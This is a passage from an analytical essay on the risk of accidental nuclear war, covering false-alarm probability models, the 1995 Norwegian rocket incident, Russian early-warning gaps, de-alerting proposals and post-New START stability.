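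The August article states that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility holds for both public samples but not for the MPs, whose views are closer to those of the people who would make the decision. Participants were also told that the system was definitely on. A real government would have to prove this to its opponents, which is a major difficulty, and outsiders still disagree about whether Perimeter ever had an automatic trigger.

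If such threats did work, they would be more dangerous than Perimeter. The trigger in the experiments was a conventional military action, detected by the kind of warning system that has produced false alarms before, so an aircraft on a training flight might be enough to start a nuclear war.

### Players who feared losing command

Fear of losing command of their nuclear forces led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter and the United States to pre-delegate launch authority. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to examine how people respond to a similar fear. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students, and 71 per cent were American. In the first scenario, the neighbour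 took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. They told some teams that the enemy could probably use a cyberattack to stop them from launching their nuclear weapons, and others that they could do the same to the enemy. The remaining teams had both the weakness and the cyberweapon, or neither.

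| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyberweapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

Teams that feared for their own command did not rush to fire first. Among players whose teams had only a weakness in their own command, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Confidence in a cyberweapon was more dangerous because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

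But many of the vulnerable teams turned to pre-delegation or automation so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another team authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the team's command system, and planned to tell the enemy. A third, which wanted to attack the enemy's command system, planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

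Schneider told The Atlantic, in an article republished by Reader Supported News as *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, that in many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted full automation. However, the 2023 study does not report how many teams chose automation or pre-delegation, so it cannot show how much more common these choices were among vulnerable teams. Players also rarely explained how they would automate a launch or whether they could do so before the crisis ended, although Perimeter took about a decade to build.

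The weakness in the game was unusually severe. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that one cyberattack could hardly disable a real command system unless that system was highly centralised and had few backups. They recommend more links and fewer central hubs, which would also make decapitation harder and reduce the need for a dead hand. However, Schneider (2026) argues that more complex networks increase the risk of accidental nuclear use.

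## Since 1986: estimating the risk that a false alarm starts a war

No false alarm has started a nuclear war, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting cases. Instead, they split the path from alarm to launch into steps, estimate how likely each step is from whatever evidence exists, and combine the results. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) asked in *Accidental Nuclear War* how often an alarm during a crisis would still be unexplained when leaders ran out of time to respond.

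### Alarms that outlast the deadline

Wallace and colleagues modelled the sequence from warning to launch. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they were prepared to launch on warning, and that both superpowers expected to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that a lengthy crisis had about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They wanted the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times and communicate better.

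*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reused the decision times from this work. The table gives the most likely value in minutes, with the range in brackets.

| Apparent attack | Leaders wait for satellites and radar to agree | Leaders accept one kind of sensor |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs heading for the United States | 15¼ (8–22½) | 20¼ (15–25½) |
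| ICBMs heading for Russia | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Submarine missiles heading for the United States | 0 (0–2½) | 3¼ (0–5½) |
| Submarine missiles heading for Russia | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

Both models assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms are resolved quickly and a few take much longer. If the average is *y* minutes and the deadline is *w* minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). Barrett and colleagues put the average between one and six minutes. The table below uses averages of 3 and 1.5 minutes.

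| Deadline | Unresolved if alarms take 3 minutes on average | Unresolved if they take 1½ minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 minutes | 19% | 4% |
| 2 minutes | 51% | 26% |
| 1 minute | 72% | 51% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the time it takes to resolve an alarm offsets halving the deadline. Faster analysis, which is one aim of AI tools that combine sensor data, could in principle make up for faster missiles, but only if the leader uses the minutes it saves. The gain disappears if he acts as soon as the first assessment arrives, or if planners respond to quicker software by setting an earlier deadline.

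Even if each alarm is unlikely to go unresolved, the chance that at least one does grows over a long crisis. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. If each had a 3.6 per cent chance of outlasting a ten-minute deadline, the chance of at least one doing so in 30 days would be 1 − 0.964²¹, or about 54 per cent. With a five-minute deadline, it would be about 99 per cent. This simplified calculation is not the one Wallace and colleagues made, but it shows how an estimate of about half can arise even when nearly all alarms are resolved in time.

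The exponential assumption is convenient, but Barrett and colleagues wanted more data to check it. If 90 per cent of alarms were easy and took one minute on average to resolve, while the other 10 per cent were hard and took 21, the overall average would still be three minutes. But about 4 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved after 20 minutes, compared with 0.1 per cent under the exponential assumption. Software that sped up only the easy cases would lower the average without helping much with the alarms that could start a war.

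### Once a year or once in 19,467 years

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, had already objected that an earlier study by Sennott and Crissey treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. The number of these conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

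She counted only threat assessment conferences, the more serious kind. There were six between 1977 and 1983, which she treated as one a year. If the president were willing to launch on a warning from a single kind of sensor, a false alarm would therefore give him an opportunity to launch about once a year.

If satellites and radar both had to show an attack, two separate false alarms would have to overlap. Marsh assumed that the second must begin within 27 minutes of the first, leaving three minutes in which both showed an attack. At one alarm a year, the chance of such an overlap is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, so the expected wait is 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, with a nine-minute window, it is 58,400 years.

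These enormous figures assume that alarms are independent, but real faults come in clusters. A faulty NORAD chip generated false reports of missiles on 3 June 1980 and again three days later. If alarms occurred independently, once a year on average, a second would follow within three days less than 1 per cent of the time. A fault in the computers behind the sensors can also make both kinds of sensor appear to report an attack. If that happened once a century on average, the expected wait for a false alarm from both would be at most 100 years, however rarely the sensors themselves failed together.

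Marsh was also describing peacetime. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of how NORAD judged whether an attack was under way during the Cold War. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two could justify high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point towards war, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs were responsible.

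### How far to believe an alarm

Counting political tension as evidence makes some sense, because the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a sensor system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, and the chance of attack on any day in a calm period is one in a million. Over a billion such days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real.

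In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might be one in 1,000 a day. A million such days would produce 990 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about half of the alarms would be real. The right-hand column shows the results for a system with one-tenth as many false alarms.

| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, old system | Alarm is real, new system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
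| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |

A leader who launches once he is 90 per cent sure of an attack would never act on an alarm from the old system, even in the crisis. He would act on every crisis alarm from the new one, including the false alarms. The better sensors would therefore have raised the rate of mistaken launches from zero to about one in 10,000 days of crisis.

The decision-maker would also respond to real attacks that he would otherwise have ridden out. Whether that is worth the risk of launching on a false alarm depends on how much he gains by launching early, which is little if his forces can survive an attack. He could avoid the problem by demanding more certainty before launching as the warning system improved, but a more reliable system also gives him a reason to trust it.

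Fear can also lead him to overestimate the chance of an attack. If he believes it is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, the new system's alarm will leave him 91 per cent sure of an attack when the real probability is only 9 per cent.

Soviet experience suggests that operators' distrust of their warning systems can make false alarms less dangerous. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) argues that operators widely regarded these systems as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly, which he lists among the factors that reduced the danger. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

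### A model of the United States and Russia

Wallace and colleagues estimated the risk during a crisis but not how often crises happen. Barrett and colleagues added this, along with the risk of a false alarm in calm times. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how failures combine. Where a launch requires several conditions at once, the model multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several routes could lead to a launch, it adds their rates. The researchers ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

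| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis in a given year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats, per country | 43–255 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences, per country | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false alarm, in calm times | 0–100%, average 33% | One case |
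| The same, in a crisis | 0–100%, average 50% | No cases |

The results are annual probabilities that the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack.

| | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |

The range matters more than the averages, because an annual risk of 0.02 per cent means a risk of about 1 per cent over 50 years, while an annual risk of 2 per cent means about 64 per cent.

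Crises account for about half the mean risk in the first column, although the model's inputs imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis a year. Dividing the mean risk of 1 per cent by the average chance of a crisis, about 2.7 per cent, implies roughly one mistaken launch for every three crises. I find that hard to believe, in large part because of the guess about leaders' behaviour.

That guess comes from a standard statistical rule for events that have never happened. The rule starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* cases in which the event could have happened but did not, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). With no cases, the estimate is 50 per cent, which amounts to assuming that leaders would launch in response to half of all serious false alarms in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues accept that the method is better at producing a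 range than a best estimate. They suspect that some of their inputs are too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail.

The absence of an accidental war does little to narrow the range of estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, would justify rejecting a best estimate above 8 per cent a year. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6 per cent. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 51 years without an accidental war would be 60 per cent, and if it were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 95 per cent.

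### What counts as a near miss

The 33 per cent figure is based on one case, in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Barrett and colleagues treat it as the only known occasion when warning data led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Podvig doubts this account. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm this, and found some evidence that officials only demonstrated the briefcase to him afterwards.

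If Podvig is right, the model has no cases of a leader holding back, and its estimate of the chance of launching in calm times rises from 33 to 50 per cent. This input rises even though his account of the incident is less alarming, because the model had counted the incident as evidence of restraint. Someone else might count it as evidence of danger, because the alarm reached the president.

Other counts differ just as widely. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* lists four serious false alarms in addition to the Cuban missile crisis. An opinion article in Warrior Maven calls claims of an American near miss "greatly exaggerated", on the grounds that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference. Podvig thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger of the 1983 satellite alarm, but he also describes much less well-known incidents. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet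 radar site in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official. The program showed a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land.

Even the official American totals mix different kinds of event. Marsh treated all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms in which the sensor site had detected no launch, but *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) shows that one of them followed real Soviet launches. Counting the disputed alarm of 6 June 1980 would raise that year's total from two to three. Barrett and colleagues also had to assume that the Soviet system behaved like the American one and that rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied in 2013. NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s.

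### The case for estimating anyway

Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers already use this kind of analysis for nuclear power and spaceflight, where they cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn how likely it is. Drawing the fault tree is useful in itself because it can reveal overlooked paths to war. Barrett and colleagues cite his estimate that deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at a rate of about 1 per cent a year from all causes. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the probability of nuclear war over the 66 years from 1945 at more than 50 per cent, equivalent to a constant risk of just over 1 per cent a year.

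This agreement is weaker support than it seems. Hellman's and Lundgren's estimates include wars that do not begin with a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman.

The models are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting war. Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if missile submarines stayed far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles took as long to arrive as ICBMs. They also tested a simplified version of Podvig's proposal that both countries keep their forces off alert most of the time, without either knowing when the other's forces were off alert. In the simplified version, a country lowers its alert level half the time.

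| Policy | Median annual risk if one country adopts it | If both do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Submarines stay far away | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |

If the assumed chance that leaders launch on a false alarm were a tenth as large, in calm and crisis alike, every figure in this table would fall to about a tenth of its value, but the submarine policy would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. The comparison still depends on other assumptions. Both countries would have to believe that the submarines were really far away, and a country that relied on their distance could be more exposed to a surprise attack from close range.

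The benefit of longer flight times also depends on how the time needed to resolve an alarm is distributed. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with an average of three minutes, extending the deadline from two minutes to ten cuts the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline from 51 to 4 per cent. With the mixture of easy and hard alarms described earlier, the same extension cuts the share only from 21 to 6 per cent.

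## Since 1991: the United States and Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept the nuclear missiles but lost much of the system for detecting an attack. Several of the radars were now in other countries, and Russia could not afford to replace its ageing satellites. The best-known false alarm of the period came in January 1995, when relations with the United States were fairly good.

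### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). A Russian radar crew saw a fast object over the Barents Sea separate into several sections, as a multistage missile would. A Trident fired from those waters could reach the Russian mainland in ten minutes, according to Frontline's *a close call*.

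Russian officers had a specific reason to fear even a single missile from the north, although Stanislav Petrov had dismissed an alarm in 1983 partly because it showed only five. A nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind their radars to the main attack that followed. Russian military writers quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) thought the rocket's path resembled that of a Trident missile fired for this purpose.

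Norway had sent a notice of the launch, dated 21 December 1994, to the embassies in Oslo. Podvig published its text on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005). According to the notice, the launch could take place during a seven-hour period on any morning from 15 January to 10 February. The notice stated that the rocket had four stages and gave coordinates that put the final splashdown about 1,800 km north of Andøya, but it did not include the rocket's size or how high it would fly. Norway had already launched more than 600 research rockets from Andøya, all of them smaller.

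Most accounts blame the Russian bureaucracy for losing the letter, but on the day of the launch a Russian government spokesman told reporters that Norway had fully informed Moscow, according to The Moscow Times. Podvig suggests that officials may have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket was different. If so, faster delivery would not have helped, because the radar crew needed to know what they would see. Norway gave notice again before launching another research rocket in January 1999. This time the Russian military announced the same day that it had detected the rocket and found it harmless, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time*.

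Accounts still differ on how far the 1995 alarm travelled. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase and followed the rocket's path with his defence minister and generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system had activated the briefcase automatically, but that officers lowered the alert within minutes and the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably stopped at the warning forces' command centre, and he rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

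Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power. The warning forces were also resisting a takeover by the missile forces and could use the alarm to prove their worth. Podvig's version relies on people who knew the system and on his understanding that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. That procedure would have made a launch in 1995 very unlikely, even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase. It offers less reassurance about a similar alarm during a confrontation, when Russian leaders might have changed the procedure.

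### A half-blind warning system

The Soviet Union had planned seven large new warning radars and finished two. Latvia demolished one of the unfinished radars after taking over its site in 1994, and an older radar at the same base closed in 1998, which opened a gap in coverage. In May 2001 a fire at a control centre near Moscow cut contact with all four working satellites, and Russia recovered only one of them. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) described this decline, and Podvig has tracked the satellites on his website since.

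| Date | Russian warning satellites thought to be working |
|---|---|
| Until 1996 | 8 or 9 |
| Early 2001 | 4 |
| Summer 2001 | 0 for almost four months |
| December 2002 | 2 |
| February 2015 | 0 |
| January 2024 | 4 |
| March 2025 | 3 |
| January 2026 | Between 1 and 4 |

Geography made Russia's shortage worse, because American radars in Greenland and Alaska can detect Russian missiles early in their flight, while Russian radars are much closer to the targets they protect. *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (Podvig, 2006) compared the warning each country could expect.

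| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of the other side's submarine missiles | About 25 minutes | 15 minutes or less |
| Time left once satellites and radar have both detected an attack | 20–25 minutes in most cases | 15–17 minutes, in some cases 10 |

The comparison assumes that Russian submarines stay away from the American coast, as they did in 2006.

Russian leaders had to fear that an attack would leave them no time to respond. By Schelling's reasoning, less warning makes being struck first more damaging, which makes a country readier to strike. Americans worried that Russia would mistake something harmless for an attack and have no second sensor to correct the error. In 1995, Russian satellites could still show that no missiles had left U.S. silos, but they could not see launches from submarines.

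Some American experts therefore wanted to help Russia repair its early-warning system, an idea Schelling had anticipated in the 1950s. Podvig thought this would increase the danger. Soviet planners had expected any nuclear war to follow hours or days of tension, in which they could disperse mobile missiles and move leaders into bunkers. They had not relied on launching on warning in peacetime. As the system decayed, its operators learned to distrust it, and a sudden repair could restore their confidence faster than it improved the equipment. "No system - no problem," he wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005). He considered the American launch-on-warning posture potentially more dangerous than Russia's, because operators might not question a system with such a good reputation.

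Advocates of repair replied that during a crisis, working satellites could assure Russian leaders that nobody had attacked. Podvig answered that leaders who believed they could manage a crisis might be more willing to start one. But his argument has a gap, because he accepted that nothing would stop Russia's leaders from trying to launch on warning. Operators who ignore a bad sensor in calm times may take it seriously when they already expect an attack.

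Russia eventually repaired much of the system on its own. New radars had closed the gaps in its radar network by about 2017, although in 2003 Podvig had thought it safe to assume that the network would never be complete. The first of the new Tundra satellites went into orbit in November 2015. The older satellites could detect a missile only against the dark background of space, whereas Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth, so they can also watch the oceans. Four are probably enough to cover all likely launch areas continuously, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, though reliable detection would probably take ten.

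Outsiders do not know how many Tundra satellites work. In December 2025 Podvig noticed that they had stopped making their usual orbit corrections and estimated that only one might be left. Days later, other satellite watchers pointed out that four of the satellites had moved west together and were still sending radio signals. Podvig conceded on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) that he might have judged them lost too soon.

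### Hotlines, notices and a centre that never opened

Washington and Moscow had started working to reduce the risk of misunderstanding decades earlier. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages took hours to arrive, they set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. A 1987 agreement created a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to exchange messages around the clock. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

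These channels have stayed in use even when relations were very bad. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not cover missiles of that range, but Russia still gave Washington about 30 minutes' notice through the centres. Advance notice changes how a warning crew interprets a launch. A missile that takes off from an announced place on an announced day is weak evidence of an attack, particularly if it is the only one.

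In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give 24 hours' notice of launches of ICBMs, submarine missiles and space rockets, stating the type of missile and its direction, according to Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026). RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as untenable. But Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, told TASS that Russia and the United States must keep exchanging notices now that their last arms treaty is gone. It is unclear whether the proposal would have covered the 1995 rocket, which was neither a weapon nor designed to reach orbit.

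In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to remove target data from their missiles. This could keep a missile fired by accident from heading for a city, but it does not prevent a launch in response to a false alarm, because crews can restore the targets as soon as leaders decide to launch.

The most ambitious remedy was a joint centre in Moscow staffed by American and Russian officers. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced it in 1998, and in June 2000 the two governments signed an agreement, which is reproduced in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000). Each side would share its data on missile and space launches, in near real time if possible, starting with launches of both sides' long-range missiles. The officers would also settle ambiguous cases together.

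The centre never opened. For years the governments argued about who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for accidents, and lawyers were still negotiating liability in Moscow in June 2008, according to the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The agreement had a term of only ten years.

The centre may not have helped much in the worst case, in which Russian radar showed American missiles approaching. An American officer could have reported that his system had detected no launch, but he might have said the same if his government was attacking, so the Russians would have learned little from his report. They also could not have checked it, because the agreement kept each side from revealing which sensor had supplied a report. Podvig worried that such a disagreement could deepen suspicion in a crisis.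 The centre would have been more useful for launches by other countries, where neither side had a reason to lie. In 1995, for example, American data could have shown that the rocket had taken off from an island in Norway and not from a submarine.

### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means making missiles physically unable to launch within minutes, for example by storing their warheads elsewhere. A false alarm could then not cause an immediate launch, even if leaders believed it. Most proposals from the 1990s and early 2000s would have let inspectors verify each side's compliance. Several would have kept about 500 warheads on alert in each country, on the theory that this was too few for a disarming first strike.

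Podvig modelled a first strike with forces of that size and found that fewer Russian missiles would survive than in 2005, because he expected Russia to keep its remaining warheads on a small number of vulnerable launchers. Russia would therefore have as much reason as before to launch on warning.

Critics also feared a race to restore alert. If both countries needed about a day to put their warheads back and one finished six hours before the other, it could use those hours to destroy missiles that could not yet fire back. Each government would therefore want to start at the first sign of trouble, and the other would see it preparing to launch. Removing warheads could thus make a crisis more dangerous, even though it made calm times safer. The objection is strongest for a country that relies on land-based missiles. The United States keeps most of its survivable warheads on submarines, so Russia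 would gain much less from a head start of a few hours.

Podvig's answer was to drop verification, since a missile without its warhead cannot launch by mistake whether or not an inspector has seen it. He proposed keeping forces off alert most of the time but returning them to alert regularly on a secret schedule, so that an attacker could never be sure of finding them unready. If missiles were off alert nine days out of ten, nine out of ten false alarms at random times would occur when no missiles were ready to launch.

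The scheme would help less in a confrontation, when leaders would probably put the missiles back on alert and be more inclined to believe an alarm. It would also fail if a spy obtained the schedule. Neither country has announced such a policy for its silo missiles, although both had already stopped keeping bombers on high alert.

### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. Donald Trump called that a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov then said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States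 did.

Washington objected that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, also pointed out that the United States had spare nuclear capacity that the president could deploy. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, attributed the treaty's end to statements like this and to American readiness to use the spare capacity.

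The end of New START affects crisis stability through the number of warheads on each missile and what each side knows about the other. If an attacker aims two warheads at every silo, it uses 800 to destroy 400 missiles. That destroys 400 warheads if each missile carries one, but 1,200 if each carries three. Adding warheads to silo missiles therefore makes a first strike against them more rewarding. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States if a race began. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges had stopped before it ended, so each side has to guess more about what the other is doing.

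Negotiations had not begun by late September 2026, when Putin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) faulted the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China. But in August Kommersant had quoted a source who said Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives either (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*). The same month, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to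 National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

American plans for smaller nuclear strikes could also affect how Russia interprets a warning. New guidance will embrace limited nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Supporters of limited options generally argue that they give a president a believable answer to a small Russian nuclear strike. But these options weaken the reasoning that helped Petrov dismiss his alarm, which was that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles. In the earlier illustration, if the share of real attacks showing five missiles or fewer rose from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, the odds of a fault would fall from 250:1 to 25:1.

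### Ukrainian attacks on radars and bombers

On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the two Russian warning radars at Armavir, near the Black Sea, and apparently damaged both. Three days later, reports described an attack on another radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. In August 2026, Podvig wrote on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Armavir radars were working again or whether the Orsk attack had caused any damage.

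Losing a radar shortens Russia's decision time, because it must then wait for another sensor to confirm an attack or act without confirmation. The Armavir radars face south, so their loss would matter little for detecting missiles flying over the Arctic from American silos. It would matter more for detecting missiles launched from submarines in the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean, if the satellites could not make up for the loss.

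The attacks are also a case of entanglement, since a country fighting a conventional war damaged equipment that Russia needs for a nuclear one. Ukrainian officials said the radars tracked Ukrainian weapons. Under its published doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. American officials told Ukraine they were concerned, evidently because Russia might see the loss of a radar as the first stage of an American attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests its leaders understood who had attacked and why. They might have been less sure if NATO had been fighting too.

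On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks hidden near Russian airfields, including one in Siberia, and destroyed several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Ukraine attacked the bombers because they were firing conventional missiles at its cities. Russia called the operation terrorism, and the United States said it had not known about the attack in advance. Trump's envoy for Ukraine, Keith Kellogg, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raised the risk of escalation.

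The loss did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, which rests mainly on its missiles. The method was more worrying, because satellites and radars built to detect ballistic missiles give no warning of small drones launched from a few kilometres away. Such drones revive Wohlstetter's problem of bombers exposed on known airfields, and they make an attack far cheaper. A government that feared a similar attack on its mobile missiles or command posts would have more reason to disperse them early in a crisis, and its opponent might take the dispersal as preparation for a strike.

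### New Russian weapons and Golden Dome

When Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as a response to American missile defences. They included Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at hypersonic speed; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Moscow argues that these weapons ensure Russia could still retaliate if the United States struck first and tried to shoot down the surviving Russian missiles. That would make a first strike less attractive and a crisis safer.

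The United States believes some Russian weapons could evade its warning system. Satellites can detect the rocket that launches Avangard, but the glider then flies lower than an ordinary warhead, so ground radars would detect it later, leaving less time to confirm an attack and predict its target. Burevestnik and Poseidon would take many hours to reach the United States, so they are poorly suited to a sudden attack on silos, but they might arrive undetected. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Poseidon also raised concerns about accidental use and escalation.

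In January 2025, Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space. His order set the goal of stopping attacks by any adversary and protecting America's ability to retaliate. If the defence worked, a president could wait to see whether a warning of a few missiles was real, because the defence would probably stop them if they were. It might also stop a missile that Russia had fired by accident.

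Moscow objects to missile defence because it gives the most help to the side that attacks first. Suppose a defence can stop 150 warheads. If Russia attacks first with 1,500, the defence stops 10 per cent of them and 1,350 get through. If the United States strikes first and leaves Russia with 200 to retaliate with, the defence stops 75 per cent and only 50 get through. Even if no American president would strike first because of this advantage, a Russian planner who thinks one might has a reason to build more weapons and to launch them before they are destroyed. The 1990 statement on strategic stability had recognised this link between offence and defence. China shares Russia's objection.

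The defence also creates new targets. FPRI (2026), an American think tank, reports that Golden Dome has spurred Russia to invest in nuclear-armed weapons that could threaten large groups of satellites, including private ones. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage both interceptors and the satellites that warn of an attack. Russia might use such a weapon to get its missiles past the defence, or to disrupt communications in a conventional war. If American officers lost their satellites, they would have to decide whether missiles were about to follow. Russian officers had a similar fear in 1995, that a single explosion would blind their radars.

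## Since 2000: the United States and China

For most of its nuclear history, China could not have launched missiles within minutes of a false alarm. It had little ability to detect an incoming attack, and it stored its warheads apart from its missiles. This would have delayed retaliation for hours or possibly days, according to the Program on Science and Global Security, a research group at Princeton. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise the United States has not made.

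China's nuclear force was also small. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. In the 1980s, when the United States was almost an ally, China had built its force to hit Soviet cities.

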